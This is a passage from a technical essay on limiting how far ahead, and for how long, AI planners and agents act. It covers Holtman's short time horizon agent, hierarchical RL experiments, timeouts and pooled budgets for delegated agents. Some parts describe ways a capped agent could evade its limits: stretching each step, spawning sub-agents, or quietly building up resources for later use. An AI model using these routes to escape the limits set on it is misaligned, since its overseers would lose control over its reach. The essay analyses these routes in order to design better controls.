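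The argument is weakest where it moves from "plausible" to "likely". A planner may have seen thousands of examples of minutes turning into hours but very few of months turning into years. Months may also differ from weeks in ways that matter, because budgets run out and people change jobs. Christiano himself says he doesn't want safety methods to rely on generalization, because he doesn't expect it to work reliably in the way people hope. But that unreliability does little to support a step cap, since a cap that works only if the planner fails to generalize also depends on how the planner generalizes.

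### Holtman's reply: count the time, not the steps

Holtman (2021) introduced the ideas of his paper less technically in *Counterfactual Planning*, a series of five posts on the AI Alignment Forum. One post describes the short time horizon agent, which plans N time steps ahead. In a comment on that post, a reader, apparently Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the algorithms of the human brain, objected that human planning has no special single time step.

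He wrote that the units of human planning cover different lengths of time, in a flexible and somewhat illegible way. "I will go to the store" is one chunk of thought but covers a large and unpredictable number of elementary actions. He expected future systems with general intelligence to plan like this too, and asked whether Holtman had any ideas for making such a system myopic.

Holtman replied that he had no novel approach to offer, only the standard one. He treats planning in chunks as a way of approximating the best plan in small time steps. The horizon can then stay in small time steps, even though the planner no longer looks at each one. His method goes like this:

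1. Set the time step of the planning world to something very short, such as a millisecond, so that it is finer than the readings of the agent's fastest sensors.
2. Treat each chunk as a policy that chooses actions and can also return a special value, "end", when the chunk is finished.
3. For each chunk and starting state, learn to predict the state in which the chunk will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect on the way. The first and second of these predictions are probability distributions.
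4. Search over sequences of chunks, and end each imagined future when its estimated time is up.

Holtman said that a Bellman equation would express the last step but did not write it out. (A Bellman equation defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.) One version that fits his description is

V(s, n) = max over C of [ Uₙ(s, C) + Σ P(s′, t | s, C) × V(s′, n − t) ],

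with V(s, n) = 0 when n is zero or less. Here n is the number of base steps left, and V(s, n) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect in that time from state s. Uₙ(s, C) is the expected reward from chunk C before the time runs out. The sum covers every state s′ in which the chunk might end and every duration t it might have.

The important term is n − t, which subtracts the number of base steps a chunk takes from the horizon. A chunk that takes 1,000 base steps therefore uses 1,000 times as much of the horizon as a chunk that takes one, and merging actions doesn't let the planner look further ahead. A cap on search depth would use n − 1 instead, with n counting chunks, so every chunk would use the same amount of the horizon, whatever its length.

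In this equation, a state's value depends on how much time is left. This is probably why Holtman says in the post that a toy version of his agent would need a more complex data structure than a Q-table, which stores one value for each action in each state. He thinks the agent is easy to build with a planner that has an explicit model of the world.

### A worked case

Suppose a purchasing agent can order boxes in batches, each of which takes five working days and saves €100. The supplier has also offered to renegotiate the contract, but the offer expires today. Renegotiating takes either 10 or 30 working days, with equal probability, and saves €500 when it is finished. The agent can't order batches in the meantime.

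Suppose first that the planner looks two steps ahead and ignores time. Ordering two batches saves €200, while renegotiating and then ordering one batch saves €600, so the planner chooses to renegotiate. Its plan covers either 15 or 35 days.

Suppose the planner follows Holtman's method with a horizon of 20 working days. It has time for four batches, which save €400. If it renegotiates and the talks are quick, it saves €500 by day 10 and then has time for two batches, which bring the total to €700. If the talks are slow, it saves nothing before day 20. Renegotiating saves €350 on average, so the planner orders batches.

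With a horizon of 40 working days, eight batches save €800. Quick talks leave time for six batches, for a total of €1,100, and slow talks leave time for two, for a total of €700. The average is €900, which is more than €800, so the planner renegotiates.

| Planner | Batches only | Renegotiate first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, any duration | €200 | €600 | Renegotiate |
| 20 working days | €400 | €350 | Batches |
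| 40 working days | €800 | €900 | Renegotiate |

If slow talks took 300 days instead of 30, the two-step planner would still expect €600 and renegotiate. The 20-day planner would still order batches, and the 40-day planner would switch to batches because its average for renegotiating would fall to €550. Planning by estimated time therefore answers the absorption argument as far as foresight is concerned, if the estimates are good and the planner applies the cut-off properly.

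The planner has to cut off the reward inside the chunk, as Uₙ does in the equation. Holtman expected the planner to average over futures that are all about N time steps long, some slightly longer or shorter. That holds when the chunks are short compared with N, but here a 30-day negotiation runs 10 days past a 20-day horizon. If the planner counted the full €500 from any negotiation started before the cut-off, its average for renegotiating would be €600 instead of €350, and it would choose to renegotiate for a saving that arrives on day 30.

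Holtman also describes the ending state and the duration as separate predictions, though they are often correlated. For example, a quick negotiation may usually mean that the supplier has agreed, and a slow one that the talks are failing. A planner that treats the two as independent would then overestimate how often negotiations fail quickly or succeed slowly. Klissarov and colleagues preserve the correlation by using a joint probability for the ending state and the duration.

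With a looser approximation, the planner could choose long plans again. Holtman defines an approximately optimal policy as one that does a reasonable job of maximizing expected reward in the planning world. The definition doesn't mention chunks or durations. With the 20-day horizon, renegotiating earns 87.5% of the best available total, which many people would call a reasonable job. A planner held only to that standard might renegotiate every time, and someone who checked only its expected 20-day savings would see little wrong.

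### When the durations are unknown

Holtman wrote that his method could fail if someone built an illegible learning system that can predict where a chunk will lead and how much reward it will earn, but not how long it will take. He said nobody could then build even an approximate short time horizon agent around that system.

He thought this unlikely to be a serious obstacle, because learning durations seemed fairly easy. To find out whether a chunk contains deception, a designer has to work out which patterns inside the system represent deception, an example of the symbol grounding problem. Learning durations doesn't require this. If the agent records the time with each observation, it can learn how long a trip to the store takes without anyone knowing how it represents a store.

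This is a good answer if the system marks where its chunks begin and end, as Holtman's does, since each chunk returns "end" when it finishes. But the objection was about planning units that are flexible and partly illegible. A neural network may plan in units that overlap or change halfway through, and time stamps don't show which activity belonged to which unit.

Byrnes returned to a related problem some months later. He worried that if programmers put a few hand-written pieces into a world model that the system otherwise learns for itself, the system might ignore them and build its own unlabeled versions of the same concepts. He told Holtman that the earlier posts had confused him because he couldn't see how they avoided this problem, and that their exchange in the comments had not cleared it up. Holtman answered that his designs change the planning world around an opaque learned network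 without modifying the network's inside, and that a designer can do this without being able to decode what the network has learned.

The disagreement seems to depend on where the planning happens. If hand-written software searches over chunks and uses a learned model for predictions, the software can subtract each chunk's duration from N, even if the rest of the model is opaque. If a network plans internally, there may be no accessible place to do the subtraction. An engineer could still limit the number of steps in the network's written plan, but would have no direct control over how far ahead the network looked to produce them.

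Even when actions have clear boundaries, an agent that learns only from completed actions can underestimate how long they take, because the longest ones are the most likely to be unfinished. Suppose an agent has started 100 negotiations. Ninety ended after an average of 10 days, and the other ten are still going after 200. The completed negotiations give an estimate of 10 days. Including the unfinished ones at their current length raises the average to 29 days, and the true average must be higher still.

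The agent will also have little data on kinds of actions it has never tried. If a planner generalizes from weeks to months in the way Christiano describes, it will have no record of month-long actions when it first plans them. It would have to extrapolate their durations along with everything else, just when the horizon depends on them most.

Training could also make the duration estimates less accurate. In the purchasing example, a planner with a 20-day horizon that wrongly expects all talks to take 10 days would value renegotiating at €700 and choose it. Over 40 days, that choice earns €900 on average, against €800 for batches. So if the developers train the whole system to earn more over 40 days, they may reinforce the wrong estimate, while the agent's nominal horizon stays at 20 days. Training the duration predictor separately, on time stamps alone, avoids this particular pressure.

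Holtman remarked that people are not too bad at estimating how long their chunks of action will usually take. This may be true of a trip to the store, but people tend to underestimate how long larger projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Even accurate estimates of the usual duration would not be enough, because a limit on reach also has to hold in unusual cases, and those can last the longest.

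### An estimate does not stop the action

Good estimates limit the consequences that a planner takes into account, but they don't make an action end on time. Suppose renegotiating takes 10 working days nine times out of ten and 200 days otherwise, and the agent knows this. With a 20-day horizon, it expects 0.9 × €700 = €630 from renegotiating and €400 from batches, so it correctly renegotiates. If it lets every chunk run to its end, in one case out of ten it will still be negotiating on day 199.

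Replanning would help here. Holtman's original agent replans at every time step, and a version with chunks could do the same and interrupt a chunk that is going badly. If the talks haven't ended by day 11, the agent can infer that this is the slow case and that no saving will arrive in the next 20 days. It would then drop the talks and order batches. To do this, it has to track how long it has been negotiating, because a stalled negotiation may look the same on day 11 as it did on day 9.

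But an agent that replans drops an action only when something else looks better over the next N steps. If the slow talks brought in small concessions worth €30 a day, they would be worth €600 over any 20-day period, more than the €400 from batches. The agent would continue the talks as long as the concessions kept coming, so a single top-level step could last for years even though the agent never looked more than 20 days ahead.

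Holtman makes a similar point in his paper about stop buttons and other safety interlocks. A learned model may predict the world wrongly in a way that leads the agent to damage an interlock, and he says no known technique provably reduces that risk to zero. He recommends several redundant safety mechanisms for any potentially powerful agent. For long actions, the natural second mechanism is a timeout that ends the negotiation after a set number of base steps, whether or not the planner expected it to be over by then.

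## Experiments on how long abstract actions become

In principle, an agent can offset a cap on its top-level steps by making each step longer. Whether it does so in practice depends on what it gains from longer actions and how well they work. Several experiments provide indirect evidence on both points. The researchers measured or varied the length of abstract actions while trying to build agents that score higher or learn faster. None of the experiments imposed a step cap for safety or gave an agent progressively fewer top-level steps to see whether the steps grew longer.

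### What counts as delay

The designer of a hierarchical agent can apply the discount to base steps or to top-level decisions. Suppose a reward is 100 base steps away, and the agent can reach it with ten 10-step actions or two 50-step actions. The table shows how much of the reward's weight remains after discounting.

| Discount | Ten actions of 10 steps | Two actions of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for each top-level decision | 0.35 | 0.81 |
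| 0.99 for each base step | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the discount applies to each decision, the value of the reward more than doubles if ten actions are merged into two, even though the reward arrives no sooner. Merging doesn't raise the value when the discount applies to each base step.

Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues (2019), in *Per-Decision Option Discounting*, see the usual discounting by base step as a defect, because a plan made of long options then gains little of the foresight that options were supposed to provide. They describe an agent choosing between a small reward nearby and a larger one farther away. Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and takes 10 steps, the far one is worth 2 and takes 100, and a single option leads to each. With a discount factor of 0.99 per base step, the rewards are worth 0.90 and 0.73, so the agent chooses the near one. With a factor of 0.9 per decision,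 they are worth 0.9 and 1.8, so it chooses the far one, and it would do the same if both were ten times as far away.

Their proposal, time dilation, uses separate discounts for three things: rewards collected during an option, the time an option takes before the next decision, and the decision itself. If the designer sets the discount on duration to 1, how long an option takes no longer affects the value of what follows it. This can also make learning more reliable, and a developer might adopt the rule for that reason alone. When the same option sometimes takes 20 steps and sometimes 80, γ raised to the duration varies a great deal, which makes the option's value harder to estimate from a few samples. Removing the duration removes that noise but adds some bias relative to ordinary discounting.

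A discount per decision acts like a soft step cap. With a discount of 0.9, the agent's horizon is roughly ten decisions, which could take ten hours or ten months. The paper's convergence proof does assume, though, that every option has a maximum duration, which a timeout would ensure.

### A fee for every switch

Agents that learn their own options can end up with very short ones. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, used the option-critic, a method in which an agent learns both what each option does and when it stops. At each step, training compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again. An agent that chooses well can't lose by choosing again, because it can always pick the same option. Training therefore tends to make options stop sooner. In their experiments, the probability of stopping at each step soon rose to 100%,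 so every option lasted one step.

This is the opposite of what the absorption argument predicts, but these agents could make any number of decisions without penalty. Harb and colleagues then penalized the agent by an amount, η, each time it switched options. They reasoned that choosing an option takes computation, while carrying it out takes very little. With the penalty, an agent learns to stay with its current option unless switching would gain it more than η.

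Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the penalty averages η(1 − γκ) per step. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.02, this is 0.02 per step for a one-step option and about 0.002 for an option with a 90% chance of continuing.

The fee is closely related to a step cap. Harb and colleagues first wrote the problem as maximizing reward while keeping the total cost of deliberation below a limit, which amounts to capping the discounted average number of switches. They replaced the limit with a fee because the capped problem takes a lot of computation to solve and doesn't suit their learning method. Their results are thus some of the best available evidence about what training under a cap on execution would produce.

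The experiments trained agents on four Atari games for up to 80 million frames, with fees from 0 to 0.03. Higher fees made options stop less often. In Amidar, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, an agent trained with a fee kept one option along a stretch of path and switched at certain intersections, where a new decision was useful. The table gives final scores for the version in which the agent considers only the immediate fee.

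| Fee per switch | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty improved every score, and the highest penalty did worse than the middle one in all four games. These scores are fairly noisy, though. In another version, which also counted the agent's future penalties, the score on Hero ranged from 0 to 19,745 depending on the size of the penalty.

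The same fee had less effect in games with larger rewards, because the agent had more to gain from a new decision. Under a hard cap of five decisions, an agent can't make a sixth however much it would gain, so a cap could create much stronger pressure to lengthen actions than any of these fees did.

*Attention Option-Critic*, a later paper on the same method, describes another way that learned options degenerate, in which the agent ends up using only one option. A cap on top-level choices would hardly affect such an agent, because its top level no longer chooses anything. The paper also calls the penalty η hard to interpret. A developer can't tell from η = 0.02 how long the options will last, and has to measure their durations after setting it.

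### When a longer timeout gave shorter actions

An agent that is allowed to take longer actions may still not take them. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments*, Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind built an agent named H2O2 and trained it on eight tasks in a first-person 3D world. H2O2's top level can choose either a base action or a goal. The lower level pursues a chosen goal until a classifier labels it as reached or a timeout expires.

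The researchers compared timeouts of 7, 16 and 32 base steps and expected longer timeouts to produce longer actions. The agent with a timeout of 16 spent roughly as much time in extended actions as the agent with a timeout of 7 but earned less reward. With a timeout of 32, extended behavior eventually declined and the reward was the lowest of the three.

Avila Pires and colleagues suspect that the longest timeout made the learning problem too hard. During about half of the first two billion frames, the agent with that timeout chose goals that the software rejected as unattainable. This gave its lower level poor experience to learn from, so most of the actions available to the top level were useless.

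Across the experiments, H2O2 typically averaged between 1.0 and 2.5 base steps per top-level decision. That average includes single base actions, so individual goals could last longer, but it is well below even the shortest timeout. A maximum duration can therefore be a poor guide to how long actions will last. However, this result comes from an agent that learned everything from scratch. The experiments didn't test training the lower level on short goals first and raising the timeout once it was competent.

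The team also varied the discount factor. H2O2 applies γ once per top-level decision, so a lower γ should encourage it to use fewer, longer actions. If ten decisions take 15 base steps, a γ of 0.9 leaves a reward with 35% of its weight, while an agent without a hierarchy would see it fall to 21%. (The paper prints 59% instead of 35%, but that is the figure for five decisions.)

As predicted, the agents spent more time in extended actions when the discount factor γ was lower, across the three values tested (0.997, 0.99 and 0.9). Lowering γ to make such an agent short-sighted would also give it a reason to take longer steps.

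But the agents with lower γ also earned less reward, and a γ of 0.997 worked best. Avila Pires and colleagues suggest that an agent with a low γ pursues short-term reward, that its lower level then learns from that poor behavior, and that longer actions leave the top level with fewer decisions to learn from. A developer who tuned H2O2 only for performance would choose the highest γ, where the incentive to stretch actions is weakest.

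### Subgoals of language-model agents

Some agents built on language models write their subgoals as text, which makes it easy to see how long each one lasts. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied one such agent, HiPER, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*. At every turn, HiPER either keeps its current subgoal or writes a new one, then takes one action. An episode lasts at most 50 turns.

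In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, HiPER's subgoals lasted 1.7 turns on average. On more than half of all turns, HiPER dropped a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. But on about 15% of turns, it kept a subgoal that had already lasted at least eight turns, so the average would be a bad basis for a safety limit here.

The STAC method adds two penalties to the training signal for the keep-or-switch decision. The agent loses 0.1 if it drops a subgoal after a single turn and 0.1 if it keeps one that has lasted eight turns or more. The agent can take the penalty and keep its subgoal, so the eight-turn threshold is not a timeout. Rewards are discounted by base turn, so discounting gives the agent no reason to merge subgoals.

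They also tested each penalty separately. The table shows averages over three training runs on ALFWorld with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model.

| Penalties | Mean subgoal length (turns) | Turns spent keeping an old subgoal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 1.70 | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| For dropping early | 4.70 | 18.5% | 89.2% |
| For keeping too long | 1.60 | 4.5% | 84.1% |
| Both (STAC) | 4.02 | 9.8% | 91.4% |

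A small change in training more than doubled the average length of the subgoals, so five of them would cover about 20 turns instead of 8.5. The agent also did better with longer subgoals, so a developer would have a good reason to make the change without thinking about caps. With only three runs per condition, the success rates for the separate penalties are too uncertain to rank, but the effect on early switching is clear.

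In WebShop, a simulated online store, STAC's subgoals averaged 2.91 turns, and the success rate rose from 61.4% to 69.3%. The longest tenth of subgoals lasted more than about 8.3 turns in ALFWorld and 5.4 in WebShop. At the end of training, 27% of ALFWorld subgoals still lasted only one turn.

Raising both penalties to 0.4 almost eliminated early switching and made old subgoals rarer, but success fell to 87.5%. The best agents sometimes needed to change a subgoal immediately or keep one for a long time.

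Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues' choice of threshold also suggests what a step cap would require. Solved ALFWorld episodes averaged 5.6 subgoals, so they divided 50 turns by 5.6 to get about nine turns per subgoal, then lowered this to eight. But episodes that required finding and placing two objects averaged 8.4 subgoals, which leaves about six turns for each.

If the agent were capped at five subgoals per episode, its subgoals would have to average ten turns for it to use all 50. That is about two and a half times as long as STAC's. On the two-object tasks, the agent would also have to merge subgoals that successful agents had kept separate. The study doesn't show whether training could achieve this. Its language models have only about a billion parameters or fewer, so these lengths are weak evidence of how long a leading model could pursue one subgoal.

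### What longer steps do for a robot

The settings of HWM, the robot planner with variable-length macro-actions from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, show that the number of steps is a poor measure of what a planner can do.

On the robot arm, HWM's top level planned only two macro-actions ahead, so capping its search depth at two would not have changed any of HWM's results there. Its lower level planned two base steps ahead. The flat planner planned six base steps ahead but failed every cup and box trial, while HWM succeeded in most of them. On drawer tasks, HWM succeeded 70% of the time and the flat planner 30%.

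In a further test, the researchers gave the flat planner a picture of the arm in position to grasp the object, and had it reach that position before heading for the final goal. Its success rose from 0% to 80% for both the cup and the box, equaling HWM's result with the same pictures. So the flat planner could already predict its movements well enough, and had failed because it lacked an intermediate target.

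For the simulated block-pushing task, the researchers let the top level plan more steps as the goal moved farther away.

| Distance to goal (time steps) | Macro-actions planned | Success with hierarchy | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 89% | 84% |
| 50 | 4 | 78% | 55% |
| 75 | 5 | 61% | 17% |

At the longest distance, the hierarchy succeeded 61% of the time with 94 million parameters in total, while a flat model with 98 million succeeded 15% of the time. Model size alone therefore does not explain the hierarchy's advantage.

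HWM covered the extra distance here mainly by taking more macro-actions. It had learned from stretches of 25 to 70 time steps, each divided into four macro-actions, so a macro-action covered at most 17.5 time steps on average. With a cap of two macro-actions at the top level, the planner would have covered about 35 time steps and probably fallen short of a goal 75 time steps away, unless the developers had retrained its higher model on longer stretches.

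One HWM experiment varied the fixed number of time steps each macro-action covers in a maze task. On the longest routes, success was 50% with 6 time steps per macro-action, 55% with 8, 77% with 10, 78% with 12 and 75% with 14. Doubling the length from 6 to 12 raised success by 28 percentage points, and going beyond 12 did not improve it further. HWM also matched or beat flat planners with as little as a third of the planning time. Better results and shorter planning times are both ordinary commercial reasons to make steps longer, at least up to a point.

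### Where longer steps stop helping

HWM's block-pushing results show that distant goals remain difficult even with longer steps. One reason is that the top level can set subgoals that the lower level can't reach. When macro-actions had a richer numerical code, the top level usually found a valid plan, but the lower level had more trouble reaching the subgoals. A code of four numbers worked best on the robot arm.

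Klissarov and colleagues describe a simpler version of the same problem. A robot that already has a skill for opening doors doesn't have to relearn the movements. But if a door sticks and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail, while a robot that chooses each movement separately could still open it.

*Mind the Gap* gives the clearest case of a hierarchy that made planning worse. In it, researchers at the University of Amsterdam added a higher level to LeWorldModel, a compact flat planner, and tested the result on the block-pushing task. They then changed how the top level searched for macro-actions and how often it replanned.

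| Planner | 25 time steps | 50 time steps | 75 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hierarchy, unrestricted search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Restricted search, with top-level replanning | – | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Restricted search, fixed list of subgoals | – | 64.0% | 22.0% |

With unrestricted search, the hierarchy did worse than the flat planner at every distance. This happened mainly because the top level could choose any numerical code as a macro-action, including codes that no real sequence of movements had produced. The higher model predicted that some of these codes would end very close to the goal, but the subgoals along the way were blurry and often impossible to reach. The lower level was not the main cause, since it succeeded 73.3% of the time at 50 time steps when the researchers gave it real intermediate states from recordings as subgoals.

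The remedy was to search only near macro-actions from the training recordings. A planner that responded to a step cap by stretching its actions far beyond the lengths it had trained on would also rely on predictions that hadn't been checked against data. This is an extrapolation, because the study didn't test longer actions specifically. The study also used a small model, and HWM got much better results with a larger one.

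The last row of the table comes close to an execution cap. The top level plans once, stores its list of subgoals, and pursues each for a fixed time without reconsidering. This worked best at 50 time steps. At 75, it succeeded about a third less often than the same planner did when it could replan. A tight cap on top-level decisions could reduce success by a similar amount.

Some tasks can't be compressed into long steps without losing information, however good the planner is. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, work out when a high-level model can have a shorter horizon than the detailed process it represents. They group detailed states into blocks, such as the rooms of a building, and treat each move from one block to another as one abstract action. The high-level model has its own discount factor, γ̄, and must never underestimate what the agent could achieve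 in detail. They prove that such a model can use a lower discount factor than the detailed process only under two conditions:

- The agent must move between blocks more slowly than it takes base steps.
- Rewards must be sparse in time.

To illustrate the first condition, suppose γ is 0.99 and every way through a block takes D base steps. Their result then implies that γ̄ can't be lower than γᴰ. If D is 10, γ̄ can fall to about 0.90, and a rough horizon of 100 base steps becomes about 10 abstract ones. The lower discount factor only makes up for the longer steps, so the agent's foresight in base steps stays the same, whereas time dilation is meant to extend it. If the agent can leave some block in one step, D is 1 there and no compression is possible.

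The second condition concerns the rewards within a block. If the agent can earn the maximum reward at every step, γ̄ again has to equal γ. If the total discounted reward from a block never exceeds the maximum reward for a single step, rewards impose no further restriction.

Trading on hourly price changes would be hard for a purchasing agent to compress into a few long steps, because both the situation and the payoff keep changing. A three-month wait for a shipment would be easy to compress, because the only payoff comes when the shipment arrives. A plan to build up resources quietly and use them much later could fit the same pattern as the wait, so the plans that a horizon cap is supposed to prevent may be among the easiest to compress.

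## Limits that bind at every level

A cap on top-level steps does limit operating time if something also forces every step to end. Suppose an agent may carry out at most N top-level steps, one after another, and its software ends each step after at most d base steps. If the steps take τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N base steps, then

τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N ≤ N × d.

Both limits are necessary because without d, one step can last forever, and without N, the agent can keep starting new steps.

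The agent that negotiates with five suppliers, each with a 10% chance of never answering, gets stuck in 41% of runs if it has no timeout. With a timeout of 20 working days per negotiation, every run ends within 100 working days, and a silent supplier delays the agent by 20 working days. Unlike a duration estimate, a timeout ends the negotiation even if nobody predicted that the supplier would be silent.

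The bound also holds however the agent groups its actions. Suppose a Tower of Hanoi player may take three top-level steps of at most 1,000 moves each. With the usual three-step plan, the player can solve 10 disks, because the two long steps take 511 moves each. Splitting the moves differently lets the player solve 11 disks, which take 2,047 moves. The player cannot solve 12 disks with any grouping, because they take 4,095 moves.

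The timeout also has to cover retries and anything the step starts. If each base step takes at most m minutes, the agent acts for at most N × d × m minutes, plus any waiting between steps.

### Fixed strides

A designer can also build the length of a step into the planner. H-JEPA, the hierarchy of Zhang and colleagues, uses a stride of two, so a plan of H steps at level L covers H × 2^(L−1) level-1 steps. In the simulated tasks, each level-1 step is a block of five base steps, so a three-step plan at level four covers 3 × 8 × 5 = 120 base steps.

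The lower levels look only as far as they need to. The horizon of level ℓ is

H_ℓ = K × s + w − 1,

where K is the number of subgoals from the level above that the planner tries to match, s is the stride of the level above, and w is the number of lower-level states that each higher-level state summarizes. Zhang and colleagues set w to 1 and s to 2 in the simulated tasks. When the planner replans as it goes, it matches only the next subgoal, so K is 1 and the lower level plans two steps ahead. Matching three subgoals would take six.

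The table shows the plan with which each version starts in the ant maze.

| Levels | Top-level steps in the plan | Base steps covered | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 115 | 18% |
| 2 | 9 | 90 | 39% |
| 3 | 5 | 100 | 73% |
| 4 | 3 | 120 | 63% |

The number of top-level steps falls from 23 to 3, while the distance the plan covers hardly changes. The pattern is even clearer in a task where the agent has to move between four rooms: plans with 23, 12, 6 and 3 top-level steps cover 115, 120, 120 and 120 base steps, respectively. The researchers chose these settings to make the planners work well, with no cap in mind. But a cap of five top-level steps would have excluded the flat planner, which succeeded least often in the maze, and allowed the three-level planner, which succeeded most often.

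A rule based on strides would also have to fix the number of levels, because a fourth level would double the coverage of the five-step plan from 100 base steps to 200.

Adding levels gets harder because each new level has to learn from longer recordings. The shortest usable recording is 16 base steps for one level, 31 for two, 61 for three and 121 for four. In the block-pushing task, where recordings are short, a four-level hierarchy had only 14% as many training segments as the flat planner and succeeded less than 1% of the time. A developer with longer recordings wouldn't have this problem, so this limit offers little protection.

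The stride does not determine how long the agent operates. In the maze, H-JEPA replans every 10 base steps, and a separate budget of 350 base steps ends an unsuccessful attempt. Zhang and colleagues also suggest training the upper levels on segments of variable duration in future. That might produce better subgoals, but the designer would need to replace the fixed multiplier with a maximum duration.

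### Timeouts at each level

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) describes hierarchical actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that limits execution at every level. The lowest level chooses base actions, and the levels above it choose subgoals. A level that receives a subgoal gets at most H attempts to reach it, where an attempt is a base action at the lowest level and a further subgoal at any higher level. Control returns upward when the attempts run out, or as soon as the agent reaches that subgoal or a goal set higher up.

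Their three-level agents for simulated robots used H = 10. The top level could set ten subgoals, the middle level could set ten for each of those, and the lowest level could take ten base actions for each of the middle level's subgoals, for a maximum of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 base actions. The two-level agents generally used an H between 20 and 30, for a maximum of 400 to 900 base actions. As with H-JEPA, agents with fewer levels had a higher limit at each level.

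de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022), in *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, state the product rule for this method: one action can last at most the product of the limits at all the levels below it. In the three-level agent, one top-level action lasts at most 10 × 10 = 100 base actions. The limits don't have to be equal. Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*, let the user choose a different one for each level.

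In their version of the method for simple grid worlds, Levy, Platt and colleagues put no limit on how many subgoals the top level can set, so it keeps setting them until the agent reaches its final goal. Each top-level action still has a maximum length, but the agent never stops if that goal is unreachable.

A timeout alone doesn't teach the upper levels to choose subgoals that the level below can reach in time. The researchers found this when they removed subgoal testing, a procedure the agents applied to 30% of their subgoals. In a test, the lower levels pursue a subgoal as well as they currently can, without their usual random exploration. If they miss it, the level that set it gets a penalty of −H instead of the usual −1. Without the tests, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in H attempts, and gave those subgoals high values.

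The upper level chose steps longer than the limit allowed, which is close to what we would expect from the absorption argument. The timeout still held, so the agents performed badly but didn't run longer. The agents also did worse when the researchers penalized every missed subgoal, including those missed because of random exploration. Levy and colleagues suggest that the upper levels then set overly cautious subgoals that were close by, so they needed more of them. Under a tight cap on top-level steps, those extra subgoals would use up much of the allowance.

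Training can also push an agent to use its whole allowance. To save computation, de Vries and colleagues designed a learning rule that considers only the longest jumps the limits permit, and they note that this gives the agent an incentive to use all of its action budget. It's therefore safer to expect the agent to reach N × d than to treat that figure as an unlikely worst case.

### When one step hands work to other agents

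Limiting the steps at each level caps the total number of base actions only if the number of levels is also limited. An agent built on a language model can often create another agent as one of its actions, and the new agent may be able to do the same. If each agent may take ten steps, three levels allow 1,000 base actions, four allow 10,000 and six allow a million, without any agent exceeding its own limit.

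*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a deployed four-agent research system got into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000. A counter at the top level might have recorded the whole loop as one unfinished step.

A pooled budget avoids this by giving all levels and all delegated agents one shared allowance of base steps. With a pool of 200, the top agent could use ten workers that take 20 steps each, one worker that takes all 200, or a chain of agents that each take one step and pass on the rest of the budget. The total is at most 200 in every case, so nobody has to know the shape of the tree in advance.

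Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove a result of this kind for a system of coding agents. Their rule is that an agent's own use, plus the budgets it gives to the agents it creates, must not exceed its own budget. The proof works upward from the bottom of the tree:

1. An agent that delegates nothing stays within its budget, because the software stops it there.
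2. Suppose every agent that a parent created stays within its budget, counting everything further down. The parent's total is then its own use plus at most the sum of those budgets, which the rule keeps within the parent's budget.
3. Repeating this step up to the top shows that the whole tree stays within the first agent's budget.

For example, a top agent with 200 base actions might keep 20 and give 90 to each of two workers. Each worker keeps 10 and gives 20 to each of four helpers. Together they can use at most 20 + 2 × (10 + 4 × 20) = 200. Retries count against the same allowance, so a helper that fails can't get a new one.

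The system applies the rule separately to six quantities: rounds of work, tool calls, tokens (small pieces of text a language model reads and writes), seconds, retries and handoffs. In an example from the paper, a parent with 100 tool calls gives 50, 35 and 15 to three agents. That leaves none for the parent, so a workable plan would have to hold some back. Ye and Tan recommend a reserve of 10–15%.

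The proof assumes that how much of the budget each tool call will use is known in advance. This is true if the budget counts calls, since each call uses one. It is harder to know for tokens, because the number a model will use isn't known until it has finished answering. When use varies at random, Talluri and colleagues get only a limit on the expected total, though they sketch a limit on the actual total that holds with high probability when each step's use has a maximum.

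In an experiment, Ye and Tan ran a team of three agents on 50 research topics, and the budgets that the parent handed out never added up to more than its own. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it, because the software could check usage only between calls. A pooled budget of calls could have been enforced exactly, though it wouldn't have limited the length of any one call.

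A parent agent must give up whatever budget it hands to a new agent. If the only rule were that a new agent's budget can't exceed its parent's, a parent with 200 base actions could create ten agents with 200 each. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) also requires that a new agent have no permissions its parent lacks, so an agent banned from making payments can't create a helper that may make them. According to the paper, its budget mechanism doesn't establish the time reliably, so a deadline needs a separate clock.

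All eight agent frameworks that Ye and Tan compared have built-in iteration limits and timeouts, but none enforces a shared budget across delegated agents. A developer who relies on the standard settings may therefore limit each agent and still have no limit on the tree as a whole. Even a shared budget covers only what its counter records. If the purchasing agent hires an outside firm that runs its own agents, their actions won't be counted.

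### A legal limit on autonomous actions

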